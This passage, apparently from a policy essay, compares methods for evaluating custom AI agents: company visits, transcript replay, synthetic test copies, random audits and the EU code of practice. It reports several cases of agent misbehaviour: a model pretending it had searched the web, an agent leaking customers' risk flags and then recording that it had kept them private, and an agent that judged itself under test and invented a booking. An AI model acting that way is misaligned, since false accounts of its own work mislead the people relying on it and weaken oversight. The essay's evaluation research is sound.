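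Visiting companies is slow, though. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. If each visit took 20 days, one team would need 600 working days, well over two years, to cover 30 companies. Some visits would be much shorter, since a narrow agent with four tools has less to test than a new model.

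The results would also be skewed towards well-run companies, which are more likely to agree to a visit and may fix problems beforehand. The tests would probably have to use a copy of the payments system, because a test that goes wrong on the live one could send real money to the wrong customer. The tests would then miss any fault that exists only in the live system.

### Replaying real transcripts with a new model

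Before switching to a new model, a provider can test it on records of what the old one did. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and generated the next response with a newer model. They graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

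After each release, they compared the forecasts with what happened. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Replay was less good at forecasting the rate itself. For GPT-5.4, it came closer than assuming no change in only 11 of the 20 categories. The worst forecast was for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product.

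Replay also makes it hard for a model to recognise a test. When another model sorted transcripts into tests and real use, it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations.

This method could work very well for custom agents. A customer's request already contains the harness's instructions and tool descriptions, so the provider would not need to rebuild the harness. But the main study left out API, Enterprise and Codex traffic, so it provides little direct evidence about custom agents.

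Agents are also harder to replay than chats. If the new model requests a record that the old model didn't, the transcript contains no result to give it. In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' use of Codex and had another model simulate the tool results. A third model tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one, and mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator also had the original transcript, the project's code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

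A provider would have much less material for replaying a customer's agent, because it doesn't have the hospital's scheduling system or the insurer's claims database. The experiment used only trajectories where the full state of the code was available. A replay programme that selected customers in the same way would favour agents with thorough records and leave out the mailbox script.

The computing cost is modest for a provider, but the loss of privacy may not be. The chat study used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, with identifying details removed. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get such data, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with about 1.8 for recent private data. WildChat is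 therefore a useful substitute for private data when testing chat, but the researchers say that agents would need separate validation.

Replay is poor at finding very rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Because replay uses existing transcripts, it also can't show what would happen if the company gave its agent new permissions.

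### Synthetic copies and the Singapore-Korea exercise

An evaluator without access to a private agent can build a similar one and fill it with invented data, as official testers have mostly done. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a joint exercise by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes tested three agents, each based on a different unnamed model, on 12 office tasks such as processing a refund, welcoming new employees and booking a flight. They checked whether the agents would expose sensitive information during ordinary work, when nobody was attacking them.

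Each institute built its own test software and ran every agent ten times on every task, for 720 runs in total. Both used a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, and had another model play the user and grade the results. Most tools were local copies, but the Korean institute connected its agents to a real Slack workspace.

In one refund case, the agent noted that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, listed them in its message to the customer, and then recorded that it had kept them private. In another case, an agent that couldn't open an airline booking site decided it was in a test and made up a reservation. Test awareness was rare and appeared in only one of the 12 tasks.

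The two versions of the test sometimes gave quite different results. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the agent called Model B completed every step correctly in 58% of runs in Singapore's software and 35% in Korea's. The share of fully safe runs differed much less, by at most 8 percentage points for any agent on either institute's tasks. Model B was the safest agent in all four comparisons. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to apply a safety result from one custom harness to another, but both harnesses followed the same basic design.

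Some agents failed too early to do any damage, so the graders excluded safety checks on steps those agents never reached. For example, a check for passwords in an email did not count if the agent never sent the email. In the Korean software, 19% of one agent's safety checks on the Korean tasks were excluded for this reason. Likewise, if a fifth of 3,000 clean sessions never reached the dangerous step, only 2,400 count as evidence about that step.

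A synthetic copy costs much less than a visit to a company and puts nobody's data at risk, but the builder's choices bias it. Baek and colleagues based their tasks on current deployments and discussions with industry, and deliberately placed secrets in the agents' way, so their failure rates don't estimate how often real agents leak data. NIST similarly distinguishes performance on a benchmark's questions from performance on the wider universe of similar questions, and evaluators have to calculate the two differently. Each agent in Baek and colleagues' study completed about 240 runs on only 12 tasks. If repeated runs of a task were as alike as in ClawsBench, the 240 runs would be worth about 24 independent ones as evidence about other office tasks.

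Official guidance on testing agents is still developing. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations because they raise extra questions, including how to design the harness. It refers readers to other guides for those.

### Random audits of real sessions

In a random audit, a regulator or provider would draw agents at random from a list and have their operators hand over the records of randomly chosen sessions. Of the four methods, only this one can directly estimate how often incidents happen in real use. The agents can't recognise the test, because the sessions are already over.

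Reading a session takes little work compared with rebuilding a harness. The larger burden falls on operators, who have to keep logs, remove personal details and answer questions. An audit also needs legal or contractual force, because careless companies will probably decline if they can.

Agents that keep no logs bias an audit in the same way as agents missing from the list, so the auditor should count "no log" as a finding about the agent instead of drawing a replacement.

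An audit can only find what has already happened. If nobody sent the claims agent a malicious document last month, its records can't show how it would respond to one. A sensible programme would use audits to estimate everyday incident rates and learn what real set-ups look like, then test attacks on synthetic copies of some of those set-ups.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's code of practice requires developers who sign it to at least "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)" when they evaluate a model (Appendix 3.2). They should base this on the integrations planned or considered for the model, and on those already in use for similar models.

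So a developer that tested a model only through bare questions and answers, while planning to sell it as a coding agent, would not be following the code. But the provision is weaker for custom agents. Existing integrations count only if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. The developer doesn't know about the mailbox script's harness, and the appendix does not instruct it to look for such harnesses. The appendix also does not specify how many set-ups to test or what share of activity they should represent.

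Other parts of the code give mixed guidance on testing custom agents. Its definition of external validity, meaning how well results predict behaviour outside the test, mentions documenting how the test environment differs from the real world and how diverse it is. But the model versions developers have to consider include the most advanced and those "used widely", which favours mainstream deployments.

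The code is also about severe, large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. An agent that refuses valid claims or deletes the wrong emails would normally fall outside it. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, so the chapter places no duty on the insurer. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu says that even those companies may show that they comply with the law in other ways, and that the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026.

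### Tests taken away from products with more users

A reasonable objection to testing obscure scripts is that evaluators could use those sessions to test products with millions of users. This is especially true since preparing a new harness can take as much effort as running many sessions in a familiar one.

Moving tests from the mainstream product to the scripts usually does little harm to the mainstream risk estimate, because an evaluator who already has thousands of results from one product learns little from another thousand. The division that best estimates the overall rate has about 7,860 mainstream tests and 387 script tests. Moving 1,000 of those mainstream tests to the scripts makes the margin of error about 7% wider for the mainstream rate and 47% narrower for the scripts.

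The objection is much stronger when the aim is to find and fix faults. If a product has 900,000 sessions a year and 0.1% of them involve an incident, halving that rate prevents 450 incidents a year. Completely fixing a script that runs every night and fails 2% of the time prevents about 7.3. Even if each script failure does 20 times as much harm, the harm prevented equals that of only about 146 of the product's incidents. Testing scripts one at a time to repair them is therefore rarely a good use of an evaluator's effort. Testing a sample to learn how dangerous the group is makes more sense, as does looking for faults in shared components or permissions that one change could fix in many scripts at once.

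The allocation formula also does not automatically favour the tail. If an incident in a script did a tenth as much harm as one elsewhere, scripts would get about 40 of the 10,000 tests.
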